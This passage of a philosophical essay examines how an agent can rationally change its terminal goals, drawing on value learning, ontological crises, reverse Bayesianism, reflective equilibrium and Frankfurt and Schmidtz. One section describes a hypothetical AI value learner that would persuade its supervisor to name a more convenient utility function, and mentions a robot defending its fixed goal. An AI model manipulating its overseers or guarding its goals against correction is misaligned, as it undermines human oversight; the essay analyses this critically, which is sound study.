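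An agent like this has no reason to protect its present preferences from evidence. Suppose the lawyer knows in advance that she has a 60% chance of finding the month absorbing if B is right and a 20% chance if A is right. Her overall chance of finding it absorbing is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%. If she does, she will leave, which will be worth 8. If she doesn't, her credence in A will rise to 0.75 and she will stay, which will be worth 7.5. Going to the charity for the month is therefore worth 0.36 × 8 + 0.64 × 7.5 = 7.68 to her, compared with 6 if she decides now, so she should welcome the month even though it may end her ambition. A lawyer who was certain of A and knew that the month might change her mind would turn it down.

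### What a value learner needs

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed building machines on this plan in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected to reinforcement learning because it produces agents whose goal is to maximise their rewards, which is not what people want from them. He suggested instead an agent that can learn and maximise a utility function it doesn't know at the start.

The forum post *value learners and wireheading* describes how such an agent chooses. It considers every history of actions and observations that might follow from an action. It scores each history by every utility function it thinks possible, weighted by the credence it would give that function after observing that history. In symbols, the value of an action a is

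V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

where h ranges over possible histories and U over possible utility functions. Because the formula uses P(U | h) and not the agent's present credence in U, the agent takes account of what it will learn along the way.

The idea also appeared in economics in the 1970s, when Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot treated a person's values as an unknown quantity that the person estimates by Bayesian updating (mentioned in London and Mohseni, 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*).

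Adding up scores from different functions requires a common scale, as Pettigrew's weighted sum did. If we divide all of B's utilities by four, leaving is worth only 2 after the month at the charity, and the lawyer should stay. With her new credences, she should leave only if B gives leaving a utility above 5. The value learner's weights are less arbitrary than Pettigrew's, since credences should follow the evidence, but the value learner still needs a common scale.

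Before any evidence arrives, the agent also needs a rule about what counts as evidence for a utility function. Dewey's agents cannot learn a utility function unless their designers supply this rule. The woman who wanted to live on a boat used the surveyor's record as her rule, and she could check it by finding out what had happened to the boats he passed. The lawyer has no list of careers that were truly worth having to compare with people's feelings about them. If B meant only that she would be happier at the charity, psychologists might be able to tell her how much one absorbing month shows. But if B means that usefulness is what makes a career worth having, she needs a view about how being absorbed in something bears on its worth.

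People can disagree about this without either of them misapplying probability theory. Suppose a colleague has the same credences as the lawyer and spends the same month at the charity, but thinks that enjoying obscure work is a sign of avoiding a challenge. He considers the experience three times as likely if A is right. His credence in A rises to 0.82, and after another month like it to 0.93, treating the months as independent evidence. Over the same two months, hers falls to 0.14. With ordinary hypotheses, shared evidence tends to bring people's credences closer, but these two move further apart every month because they disagree about whether the evidence supports A.

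### When the agent can influence what it learns

A badly chosen rule can give the agent a reason to interfere with its own learning. Suppose a machine has the lawyer's credences and utilities, and its rule is that the right function is whichever one its supervisor names on Friday. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8 if it waits for an honest answer and 12 if it talks the supervisor into naming B, so it will persuade the supervisor if it can.

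In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which this problem arises for some types of agents and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

The machine wrongly treats the supervisor's answer as evidence even when the machine itself has caused that answer. If the supervisor would name B whichever function was right, hearing "B" should leave the machine's credences at 0.6 and 0.4. Its best option would then be worth only 6, and it would do much better to wait for the honest answer. A machine with a good rule of evidence therefore prefers to be taught properly. With a bad rule, it behaves rather like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents, which look for whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

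### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker kept the utility function fixed in a different way. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that we can usefully treat people's tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. The title is the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which economists had usually taken to mean that there is nothing more to discuss once an explanation reaches a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker thought one shouldn't argue about tastes for the same reason one doesn't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who sees behaviour change should therefore keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

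Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that people want music appreciation, not hours of listening for their own sake, and that they produce this appreciation from their time and a stock of skill and experience. Each hour of listening adds to this stock, so later hours produce more appreciation.

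Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 1 to each unit of music appreciation and 2 to an hour of tennis. When she first hears string quartets, an hour of listening gives her one unit, so she plays tennis. A few years later, an hour of listening gives her three units, so she goes to a concert. She now needs twenty minutes instead of an hour to produce a unit of appreciation, but she still assigns each unit the same utility.

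Harmful addictions work the other way round. Stigler and Becker suggested that a heroin user wants euphoria, and that each dose reduces the euphoria he can get from later ones. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Someone who foresees this may never start taking heroin.

The concert-goer has become better at getting something out of music, whereas in value learning she would have discovered that music is better than she thought. The lawyer's month at the charity might have changed her in the same way as the concert-goer. In both accounts, however, the person's ultimate standard stays the same.

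Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly and that it was easy to find behaviour it didn't yet explain. They asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations were. That is a reasonable test for a research programme in economics, but a fixed utility function that helps to explain what people do may not describe what they want. If the commodity is vague enough, we can describe almost any change of goals as a change in the resources needed to produce it, much as we can find a utility function over whole histories for any behaviour. We could say that the lawyer always wanted "fulfilment", and produced it first from status and later from service. We could even say that a father who stops caring about his daughter always wanted "attachment", and that producing it through her came to take more resources. But he wanted her to be safe, and would have wanted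 this even if he got nothing from it.

### The regress of higher utility functions

Value learning and stable tastes both explain a change in what someone pursues in terms of something else that stays fixed. One can then ask whether the fixed thing could rationally change too.

Suppose the lawyer replaced utility function u with v, and that this was rational because she also had a higher function W, which values wanting what is worth wanting and ranked the change as an improvement. There seem to be three things we can say about W:

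1. She could never rationally revise it. In that case the original puzzle applies to W, and she has the usual reasons to protect it from change.
2. She could revise it if a still higher function approved. The same question then arises about that function, and so on without end.
3. She could rationally revise it without the approval of any higher function. But then she might have revised u in the same way, and didn't need W to make the change rational.

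A value learner might try to avoid this problem by being uncertain about its rule of evidence as well. The lawyer could give a credence of 0.5 to her own view of what an absorbing month means and 0.5 to her colleague's. If the two views would shift her credences by equal amounts in opposite directions, they cancel out, and she learns nothing from the month until she has some evidence about which view is correct. She then needs a rule for interpreting *that* evidence. However many levels of uncertainty it adds, an agent that changes its credences only by conditionalising has settled at the start what it would conclude from every possible course of experience.

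Beliefs face a regress of the same kind. A Bayesian agent has to begin with some prior credences, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which ones. Few people conclude from this that nobody can learn anything. So the regress doesn't show that value learning fails, only that an agent can't use it to revise the standard it is learning about. (One might add that whatever it can revise in this way was never a terminal goal.)

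How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. If it is very general, such as doing what is worth doing, almost every goal we would recognise in a person's life is open to revision, including the partnership. But such a standard gives hardly any guidance by itself, so the goals the agent adopts depend almost entirely on the rule of evidence. A specific standard, such as doing whatever one's supervisor approves of, gives plenty of guidance but may well be wrong. An agent with the wrong standard would have the same reason to defend it as Omohundro's robot had to keep caring only about chess.

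### Describing the options more finely

People also change what they pursue when they notice differences they had overlooked. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they think they must either fight over it or divide it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

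London and Mohseni aim to prove that this sort of reflection is worthwhile. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that the agent's utility function stays fixed, so a similar theorem about reflecting on one's values needs another way to relate the agent's utilities before and after reflection.

They work in a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in the 1960s. In the vNM theorem, the outcomes are fixed from the start. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, acts, states of the world and consequences are all propositions, and an agent gives each one both a probability and a utility. Any proposition can be divided into more specific ones, and its utility is their weighted average. If there are two ways of carrying out act A, then

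U(A) = q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two ways and q is the probability of the first, given A. London and Mohseni call it a refinement when an agent that had been treating A as a single option starts to distinguish the two. Before refining, it doesn't know what u₁, u₂ and q will turn out to be, but it has beliefs about them.

They place two conditions on these beliefs. The main one, the refinement reflection principle, is

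U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where U₀(A) is the agent's present utility for A and E is the average over what it might find. The agent must not expect reflection to raise or lower its opinion of A overall. Suppose the lawyer gives the partnership a utility of 10, but thinks there is an even chance that careful thought would reduce this to 6 and an even chance that it would change nothing. She violates the principle, and should already be valuing the partnership at 8. The other condition is that she thinks it possible that the two ways of doing A will differ in utility.

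The theorem states that if these conditions hold and an agent refines the option it currently likes best, its expected utility strictly increases. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and exceeds it if the numbers differ and both have positive weight. Without refining, the agent gets the average, which equals the present utility of A by the reflection principle, whereas refining lets it pick the better version.

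Suppose taking half the orange has a utility of 5 for the arborist. She thinks there is an even chance that, on reflection, taking the seeds will be worth 8 and taking the rind 2. Otherwise each will be worth 5. If she were equally likely to get either part, the average would be 5 in both cases, as the principle requires. But she can choose after reflecting, so she would take the seeds in the first case, which raises her expected utility to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.

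Reflection usually takes time. London and Mohseni show that when each refinement adds less than the one before, the agent should continue until the expected gain from the next refinement is smaller than the value of the time it would take. If successive refinements would add 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and each takes time worth 0.5, the arborist should stop after two.

Refinement can also help someone whose values conflict. Suppose you must decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Honesty favours telling him and compassion favours silence, and you don't know how to weigh the two values. On reflection, you may see that you could tell him privately and offer to help. If this is at least as good as every alternative by both values, and better by one, you no longer have to weigh them. London and Mohseni prove only that such an option may turn up.

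Their result depends on the agent being able to choose between the versions it has distinguished. If the arborist realises that some oranges have seeds and others don't, but can't tell which kind she has, the distinction gives her no new option. The benefit in the theorem comes from having more options, and she measures it on a scale she accepts throughout.

London and Mohseni conclude broadly that agents should treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses and refine their values before they maximise. But the changes they have in mind make an agent's existing commitments more precise, and they say explicitly that they are not modelling the transformation of preferences. The young Russian shows why the distinction matters. He values keeping the land at 0 now and expects to value it at 10 in middle age, so he violates the reflection principle. He hasn't made a mistake, since he regards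 the change as corruption and sees no reason to anticipate it in his present utilities. The principle is plausible only for changes that an agent already trusts, and the theorem doesn't help the agent decide which changes to trust.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

Besides dividing an outcome into finer ones, a discovery may show that the things an agent's goal refers to don't exist. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines a machine that understands the world through classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms, so if it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the function no longer assigns a value to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. Hibbard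 considered a similar case in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He thought that an agent that couldn't match its utility function to anything in its model might fail, or might keep learning in the hope of finding a match.

Defining utility only in terms of what the agent perceives would avoid the problem, since that part of its model doesn't change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for those effects.

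His own proposal is to look for a function φ that translates each state in the new model into a state in the old one, or into several old states with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it corresponds to, so if U is the old utility function, the new one is U ∘ φ.

To find φ, de Blanc uses only the structure of the two models, not any names the states may have. He also looks for a function that translates from the old model to the new. With a good pair of translations, either model should be usable for making the other's predictions. For example, one can translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what happens if the agent moves left, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold for every action, in both directions,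 and for what the agent would see in each state. De Blanc adds up the differences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions, and chooses the translations with the lowest total.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave the correspondence below. In the last column, we use the same translation to score a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

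| New cell | Old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent maximizes the translated function by standing at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the translation gives the middle cell about half the value of the second cell. The old goal didn't imply this, because the old model had no middle cell. The procedure filled this gap in the agent's values based on how the cells are connected.

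The answer seems harmless in this case but might not be in others. Suppose a man's highest goal is to please God, and he comes to believe that there is no God. In his old model, living kindly pleased God. A translation based on structure might match living kindly in the new model with pleasing God in the old one, and he would carry on as before. Some people who lose their faith do that, while others feel that the goal has lost its point. He can't determine which response is right from the structure of his two models.

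De Blanc presents his method as a starting point rather than a solution. He calls it ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

### Discovering new possibilities

An agent's old model may be correct but incomplete. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence only rules possibilities out. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) develops a theory of how a rational agent's beliefs should change when the agent discovers possibilities it had never considered.

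One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and drowning as possible outcomes, but could not have included finding a new continent. Another concerns French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They didn't know that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors already knew about the bowls and the disease, and people later discovered a link between the two.

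In the theory, a state of the world specifies which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises this to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. The agent has to give the new states some probability. Karni and Vierø show that, under their axioms, it should take this probability proportionally from the old states. Suppose Columbus had given reaching India a probability of 0.6 and turning back 0.4. If he now gives the new continent 0.25, the others fall to 0.45 and 0.30, and India is still one and a half times as likely as turning back. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new continent should get. Karni and Vierø reply that the usual Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's prior probabilities either.

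For utilities, they add an axiom called invariant risk preferences, which requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences exactly as it did before the discovery. The new utility function therefore extends the old one. If drowning had utility 0 for Columbus, turning back 0.4 and India 1, those values stay the same, and he adds one for the new continent, which could be 3 or 0.1. The discovery may therefore change what he tries to do for the rest of his life without changing how he compares the outcomes he already knew about.

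Later work relaxed some of the theory's limits. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) allowed a discovery to rule out some old states while adding new ones. Karni and Vierø (2016) considered agents that expect to discover something they can't yet imagine and assign that unknown consequence a utility in advance.

The axiom about risk clearly distinguishes a discovery from a deeper change of goals. Suppose the lawyer had never thought of working for tenants. Before she discovered that option, dismissal had utility 0 for her, a quiet country practice 0.4, and a partnership 1. If she now gives the charity a utility of 2 and keeps the other three utilities the same, she has extended her utility function. But suppose the discovery also makes the partnership seem hollow, so that she would give up the country practice only for a gamble with at least an 80% chance of the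 partnership and dismissal otherwise. The country practice has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 on the same scale. She already knew all three options, but her ranking of lotteries between them has changed. Karni and Vierø's axiom excludes this change, though it seems a natural response to finding a new vocation.

### Changes that are not learning

The woman who lost interest in the sea after a winter of thinking about her life is even harder to fit into these accounts. She had discovered nothing new about boats or herself, and she distinguished the same outcomes as before. De Blanc's translation would leave her utilities unchanged because her model of the world hadn't changed. Reverse Bayesianism would do the same because every outcome was already familiar. London and Mohseni's theorem doesn't apply because she lost a commitment rather than making one more precise. On the value-learning account, she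 found evidence against the function that favours the sea, but conditionalisation starts from an observation, and she may have made none. These accounts also don't cover the young Russian's slide into comfort if he simply comes to care less about the peasants.

Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice treat an agent's fundamental preferences as fixed, and so allow no genuine preference change. Their alternative, in *A model of non-informational preference change*, represents each option as a point in a space with many dimensions. Only some of these dimensions motivate the agent at a given time, and its preferences can change when different ones start to motivate it. For example, the lawyer might compare jobs by prestige, usefulness and hours. She prefers the firm while only prestige motivates her, and switches to the charity if usefulness takes its place, even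 if she learns nothing new about either job.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* classifies models by what they allow to change. In the simplest, preferences change only because of new information. In the next, an agent's prior beliefs can also change, but its fundamental desires stay fixed. Only the most general model lets fundamental desires change as well, so only it could represent the woman's loss of interest in the sea without inventing hidden evidence.

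Even a model of that kind may leave the original question open. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares a Bayesian model by the philosopher Richard Bradley with a rival by Sven Ove Hansson. Both models cover how an agent should adjust its other preferences to stay consistent once some have changed. Grüne-Yanoff argues that the Bayesian model is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change. If the utility of life at sea falls to 0.4, the woman can use a model of this sort to decide what to do about the sailing lessons she had booked, but the model takes the fall itself as given.

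## How people reason about what to want for its own sake

A model with changeable desires can represent the woman losing interest in the sea, but it leaves out her thinking that winter about what was worth wanting for its own sake. Many philosophers regard such thinking as ordinary reasoning. In the everyday sense, being rational involves responding to reasons and making one's attitudes fit together, and people seem to do both when they reconsider their ends.

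### Hume's denial

The classic opposing view comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* quotes his remark that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. He thought people use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover facts, including what causes what, but that neither kind of discovery moves anyone to act by itself. If you learn that a bridge is unsafe, you stay off it only because you don't want to fall. Hume also argued that a passion doesn't describe anything, so it can't be false as a belief can, and therefore can't strictly be contrary to reason.

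Hume thought argument could change desires. Someone may fear a thing that doesn't exist, or want a means that won't work, and the feeling usually goes away once they see the mistake. He also noticed that calm, settled desires often prevail over violent ones, and thought people mistook the influence of the calm ones for the work of reason. But he denied that reason could find fault with wanting something for its own sake once any factual mistakes were corrected. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn says that most theorists still take such preferences as given. He belongs to the minority that thinks a change in them can be rational or irrational.

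"Take the necessary means to your ends" is itself a norm, which is awkward for Hume's followers. People who break it are open to criticism whether or not they want to follow it. If a scientific view of the world has no room for norms by which to criticise ends, it is hard to see why it should have room for this one. The encyclopedia suggests that it would be more consistent to be sceptical about all practical reason, which may have been what Hume intended.

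His followers can still criticise one of a person's ends by appealing to that person's other ends. A desire for leisure may have to give way if it frustrates professional success that the person cares about more. This criticism requires no values beyond the person's own. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire-based theory, no other kind is available, so a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows which button would start it, ought to press the button. On a value-based theory he presumably ought not to, because what people have reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing. Both sides can accept that people revise some ends to fit others, but they disagree about whether ends can be criticised on any other grounds.

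### People have no complete utility function

The puzzle about changing goals starts with an agent that has a complete utility function. People don't have one, because their wants are incomplete and some of them conflict. They don't have a number in mind for every possible outcome, and their choices are too inconsistent for anyone else to work the numbers out. For example, some students ranked two job offers one way when choosing between them and the other way when naming a salary, so no single utility function fits both rankings.

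Suppose the lawyer cares about distinction and about being useful, and scores her two options like this (the figures are invented):

| | Distinction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 9 | 3 |
| Tenants' charity | 2 | 8 |

If she gives distinction a weight of w and usefulness a weight of 1 − w, the partnership is worth 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w, and the charity is worth 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w. The partnership is worth more if w is above 5/12, or about 0.42. An agent with a complete utility function has an exact value for w. But suppose everything the lawyer has ever chosen, felt or thought about such matters only places w between 0.3 and 0.6. She doesn't prefer either option, because the charity is worth more at 0.3 (6.2 to 4.8) and the partnership is worth more at 0.6 (6.6 to 4.4).

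She is not indifferent either, because then any small improvement to one option would make her prefer it. If the firm offers her a slightly better office, which adds 0.1 to the value of the partnership, the tipping point moves from 0.42 to 0.41. That is still inside her range, so she still has no preference. She therefore violates the completeness axiom. We can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions, one for each weight between 0.3 and 0.6, and say that she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

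If she thinks the matter over and settles on a weight of 0.35, she will leave the firm without going against any preference she had, because she has only filled a gap in her preferences. Settling on 0.1 would be a bigger change, because it would reverse a preference she definitely held. Suppose a judgeship scores 10 for distinction and 2 for usefulness, and a village practice scores 1 and 5. Every weight in her original range favours the judgeship, but at 0.1 the village practice wins by 4.6 to 2.8. People do both when they reflect, and they often can't tell which they are doing.

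Perhaps the lawyer ought to complete her preferences, as a defender of expected utility theory might say. But a weight of 0.3 would satisfy the axioms just as well as a weight of 0.6, so she needs some other way to choose between them.

### Making a vague end definite

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs on a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until he got there, with no changes or stops on the way. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, imagines a commuter who hears this and says we should build it. Millgram thinks the right answer is "build what?", because the description wasn't yet definite enough for a supplier to bid on a single part. Somebody had to finish deciding what the goal was before anyone could look for means to it.

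Many of the ends people live by are this vague, including "a good life". Aristotle said that we deliberate about means and not about ends, which seems to rule out reasoning about what a good life is. But the philosopher David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's phrase for means also covers whatever would count as part of achieving the end, as a friendship can be part of a good life without being a way to get one. On this reading, people can also deliberate about what an end consists of. Aurel Kolnai had already defended the bolder claim in the title of his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*.

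In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing what to do from a rule. A deduction would need a rule that applied to every possible act without exception, and he denies that our initial ends and norms must be like that. Someone who specifies an end can therefore add qualifications to it along the way.

A man might retire at sixty wanting a good life without having decided what that would be. His first idea is to do as he likes and have no obligations. He tries this in the spring, and by May he is inventing errands and envying his sister, who looks after a neighbour's children. He also wants to stay close to her and keep his mind sharp. "Being useful to a few people I know well" fits these ends much better than "having no obligations" did, so he adopts it. He starts teaching the neighbour's son mathematics and turns down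 a year-long cruise that would have been the obvious choice under his first idea.

His standard is how well each version fits with everything else he cares about. Richardson proposed this in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, as an answer to the worry that people specify their ends arbitrarily. He added that someone needs a trained perception of the situation to notice which of his ends it affects. The retired man noticed his envy, for instance, and took it seriously. He couldn't have used a utility function instead, because his original end gave him no ranking of the cruise and the lessons. (London and Mohseni's refining agent, by contrast, already has a utility for each option before it starts to reflect.)

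One objection is that the man has reasoned only about the parts of his end, never about the end itself. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that you can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise, or about a maroon tie without asking whether to wear a suit. That is true, but "exercise" is clear enough that running and cycling obviously both count, whereas nobody can say whether a year at sea counts as a good life without first saying more about what a good life is. The man also ends up wanting to be useful for its own sake. The objection does hold for his vaguest end, because he never asked whether to want a good life at all, though it is hard to imagine what rejecting that would involve.

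Making ends definite can also reveal a conflict. Millgram argues in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, that learning what the things we desire are really like can show that they are incompatible, and that rationality then requires us to revise something. A couple may want both "independence" and "a close family" for years, and find out only when a parent falls ill that they can't have both as they imagined them.

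### Adjusting ends to one another

John Rawls described a way to deal with such conflicts in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He tested principles of justice against firm judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust. If a principle and a judgement conflict, we may revise either one, continuing until they all fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. People can also apply this method to their own ends.

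In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) describes a conflict between her vegetarianism and her wish to be a good guest. When she visited her extended family in Hungary, she kept refusing the food they had prepared because it always contained meat. She came to see this as a failure of hospitality, and decided that she had to change her eating habits and even try to enjoy the meat, since in her view a good guest takes pleasure in what she is offered.

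Callard held hospitality fixed and changed the rest. Another vegetarian at the same table might treat nothing as fixed. She has always valued not eating meat for its own sake. She agrees that a good guest enjoys whatever the hosts provide, and she judges it wrong to refuse the stew her grandmother spent all day making.

She can't keep all of these, so she first tries giving up the judgement about the stew. She imagines a guest refusing a meal she had spent a day making, and still thinks refusing would be wrong, so she keeps the judgement. Next she asks what would be bad about eating this stew. She imagines her portion being thrown away instead, and can't see that anything would be better. She realises that she cares about the animals, and that abstaining matters to her only where it spares them. She replaces her old end with a narrower one, that no animal should suffer for her food, and eats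 the stew.

Her grandmother is delighted and offers to have a goose killed for tomorrow. Accepting would conflict with the guest's new end, but her principle about guests requires it. She is sure it would be wrong to have the goose killed on her account, so she revises the principle too. She now thinks a good guest should tell the hosts early what she would enjoy, and accept what is already on the table.

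| | Before the visit | After the goose |
|---|---|---|
| Her end | Never to eat meat | That no animal should suffer for her food |
| Her principle | A good guest enjoys whatever the hosts provide | A good guest tells the hosts early, and accepts what they have already made |
| Her judgement about the stew | Refusing it would be wrong | The same |

She has lost one terminal goal, abstaining from meat, by reasoning about it. Throughout, she judged her commitments by whether they fitted together, and she was willing to revise any of them. No utility function could have represented her commitments at the start, because they required her both to eat the stew and not to eat it. They also did not cover everything in advance, since she had to decide about the goose when it came up.

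Some philosophers think this achieves very little. In a footnote, Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* cites a view on which testing one's commitments for coherence is "trivial", because it only makes them explicit and consistent. That view understates what the vegetarian's reasoning did, since she could have become consistent in several ways. She could also have decided that hospitality mattered less than she had thought, and gone without dinner. Coherence allows both results, so it can't be her only reason for preferring one of them. She relied on particular judgements that seemed right to her, and someone with different judgements might reach a different result.

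Another difficulty is that people can conclude that they ought to value something without coming to value it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a woman who realises that caring about her appearance detracts from her commitment to equality. She may judge that she shouldn't care about her appearance, yet go on caring. Michael Smith, whom Callard quotes, holds, however, that systematic reasoning by itself creates new desires that don't derive from others, and destroys old ones, because the new set seems more rational. Experience suggests that this sometimes happens. The vegetarian may lose her attachment to abstaining as soon as she thinks of the bin, but still feel sick at the smell of meat for years.

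### Wanting to want something else

People often want to be rid of a desire they no longer approve of. Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. In a 1971 article, he contrasted two drug addicts, one who rejects his craving and one who approves of it and wants to have it.

The same can happen with a terminal goal. Suppose a man wants his brother's business to fail. He would gain nothing from this and wants it for its own sake. One day he notices how much a rumour of bad debts has cheered him up, and asks himself whether he wants to be someone who feels like that. He would rather be glad when his brother does well, so he stops looking up the company's accounts and starts helping with deliveries on Saturdays. A year later, he finds that he worries when orders fall.

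He used his desire to be a different sort of brother as the standard. A vNM agent can have such desires too, since the outcomes it ranks can include which goals it will have. But the man has no ranking that compares being rid of his envy with everything else in his life. He has decided he doesn't want to be envious, but not how many Saturdays he would give up for that, or what he would do if being kind to his brother began to harm his own children.

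It isn't obvious why the man's second-order desire should have more authority than his envy. He may have it only because he dreads what people would think of him if they knew about the envy. He could ask whether he wants to have this desire, but then he faces the same regress as an agent that appeals to ever higher utility functions. Gary Watson placed the authority in a person's judgements about what is valuable, which can conflict with what moves him. Frankfurt later wrote, in a passage Schmidtz quotes, that nobody can ask how he should live unless he already cares about some things. Frankfurt added that these things need not stay fixed forever. On that view, the regress ends at whatever the man now cares about, which is enough for him to reason with.

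Callard thinks that approving or disapproving of our desires in this way can't give us new values. Suppose someone values only three things, her family, her work and her independence, and asks whether her work is really valuable. If she consults all her values, her answer will be biased toward her work, because it is one of them. She could leave it out and ask whether someone who valued only family and independence ought to value work as well. But even if the answer is no, she still won't know what to do, because she isn't that person.

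This seems right about acquiring a value from nothing, but it is less of a problem for the envious man, who already had some affection for his brother and only needed to endorse it.

### Needing something to want

Other people have too few ends to choose between. Schmidtz's main example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but wants goals to pursue, and in particular a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

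Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends. He argues that surgery need not then be only a means to having a career, because people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, much as MacIntosh argued about deterrence. For example, Schmidtz loves to write, and developing this devotion may have been what got him a job at a research university, but he won't necessarily stop wanting to write when he retires.

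The difference appears once the person no longer has the earlier end. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But she no longer has the goal of settling on a career because she achieved it by settling on surgery, and her reasons for practising surgery remain.

MacIntosh's agents also adopted ends because having them was useful. An agent could calculate which utility function to adopt because the partner with the wire would accept only certain ones. But Kate's wish for a career doesn't help her choose between careers, since any of them would satisfy it. Schmidtz suggests that she compare them by how much each would give her to live for. He offers this as rough guidance and likens it to the advice to buy low and sell high, which is a sound test of an investor's success but doesn't specify which shares to buy.

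Much of this guidance concerns how well an end would suit the person pursuing it. Kate also plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so music will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. An end should also be difficult enough to absorb her. Building model ships, for example, would lose its point if each one took only a moment. The end needn't be the most important one available. Someone may believe that ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, yet feel overwhelmed by the first and find in the second a reason to get up in the morning.

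An end can also satisfy someone completely and still be a poor choice. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. His choice is optimal by his own utility function, but he might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz warns against being too confident about such cases from the outside.

Kate may go through all this and still find no decisive reason to choose one career over another. Schmidtz thinks she should then pick one, just as someone who needs a car should eventually buy one of several equally suitable models, because by then waiting is worse than choosing. She can expect to grow into the career, and as she does, she will acquire more definite criteria for judging later choices, such as whether a new post would let her operate on children. She didn't have these criteria at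 eighteen, so she couldn't have used them then.

Kate's chain of reasons may have to stop at something she simply wants, such as having things to live for. Schmidtz tries to avoid this by making the chain circular. People begin with a biological drive to survive, which gives them a reason to find things to live for, because having such things strengthens the will to survive. Once they have found them, they want to survive in order to pursue them, so survival is no longer a goal they just happen to have. He compares the original drive to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind.

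One could still doubt that Kate pursues surgery for its own sake. Settling on a career is a goal she can complete, but her desire for things to live for may last all her life, and surgery might then be a means to satisfying it. Schmidtz answers that even this desire can be satisfied, since Kate might one day have so much to live for that she ought to turn down a worthwhile new project.

The circle seems to show that someone can have reasons for choosing final ends without a fixed highest standard. But a committed gangster could complete the same circle. Schmidtz accepts a limit of this kind, since he claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves.

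### Learning to value what one cannot yet appreciate

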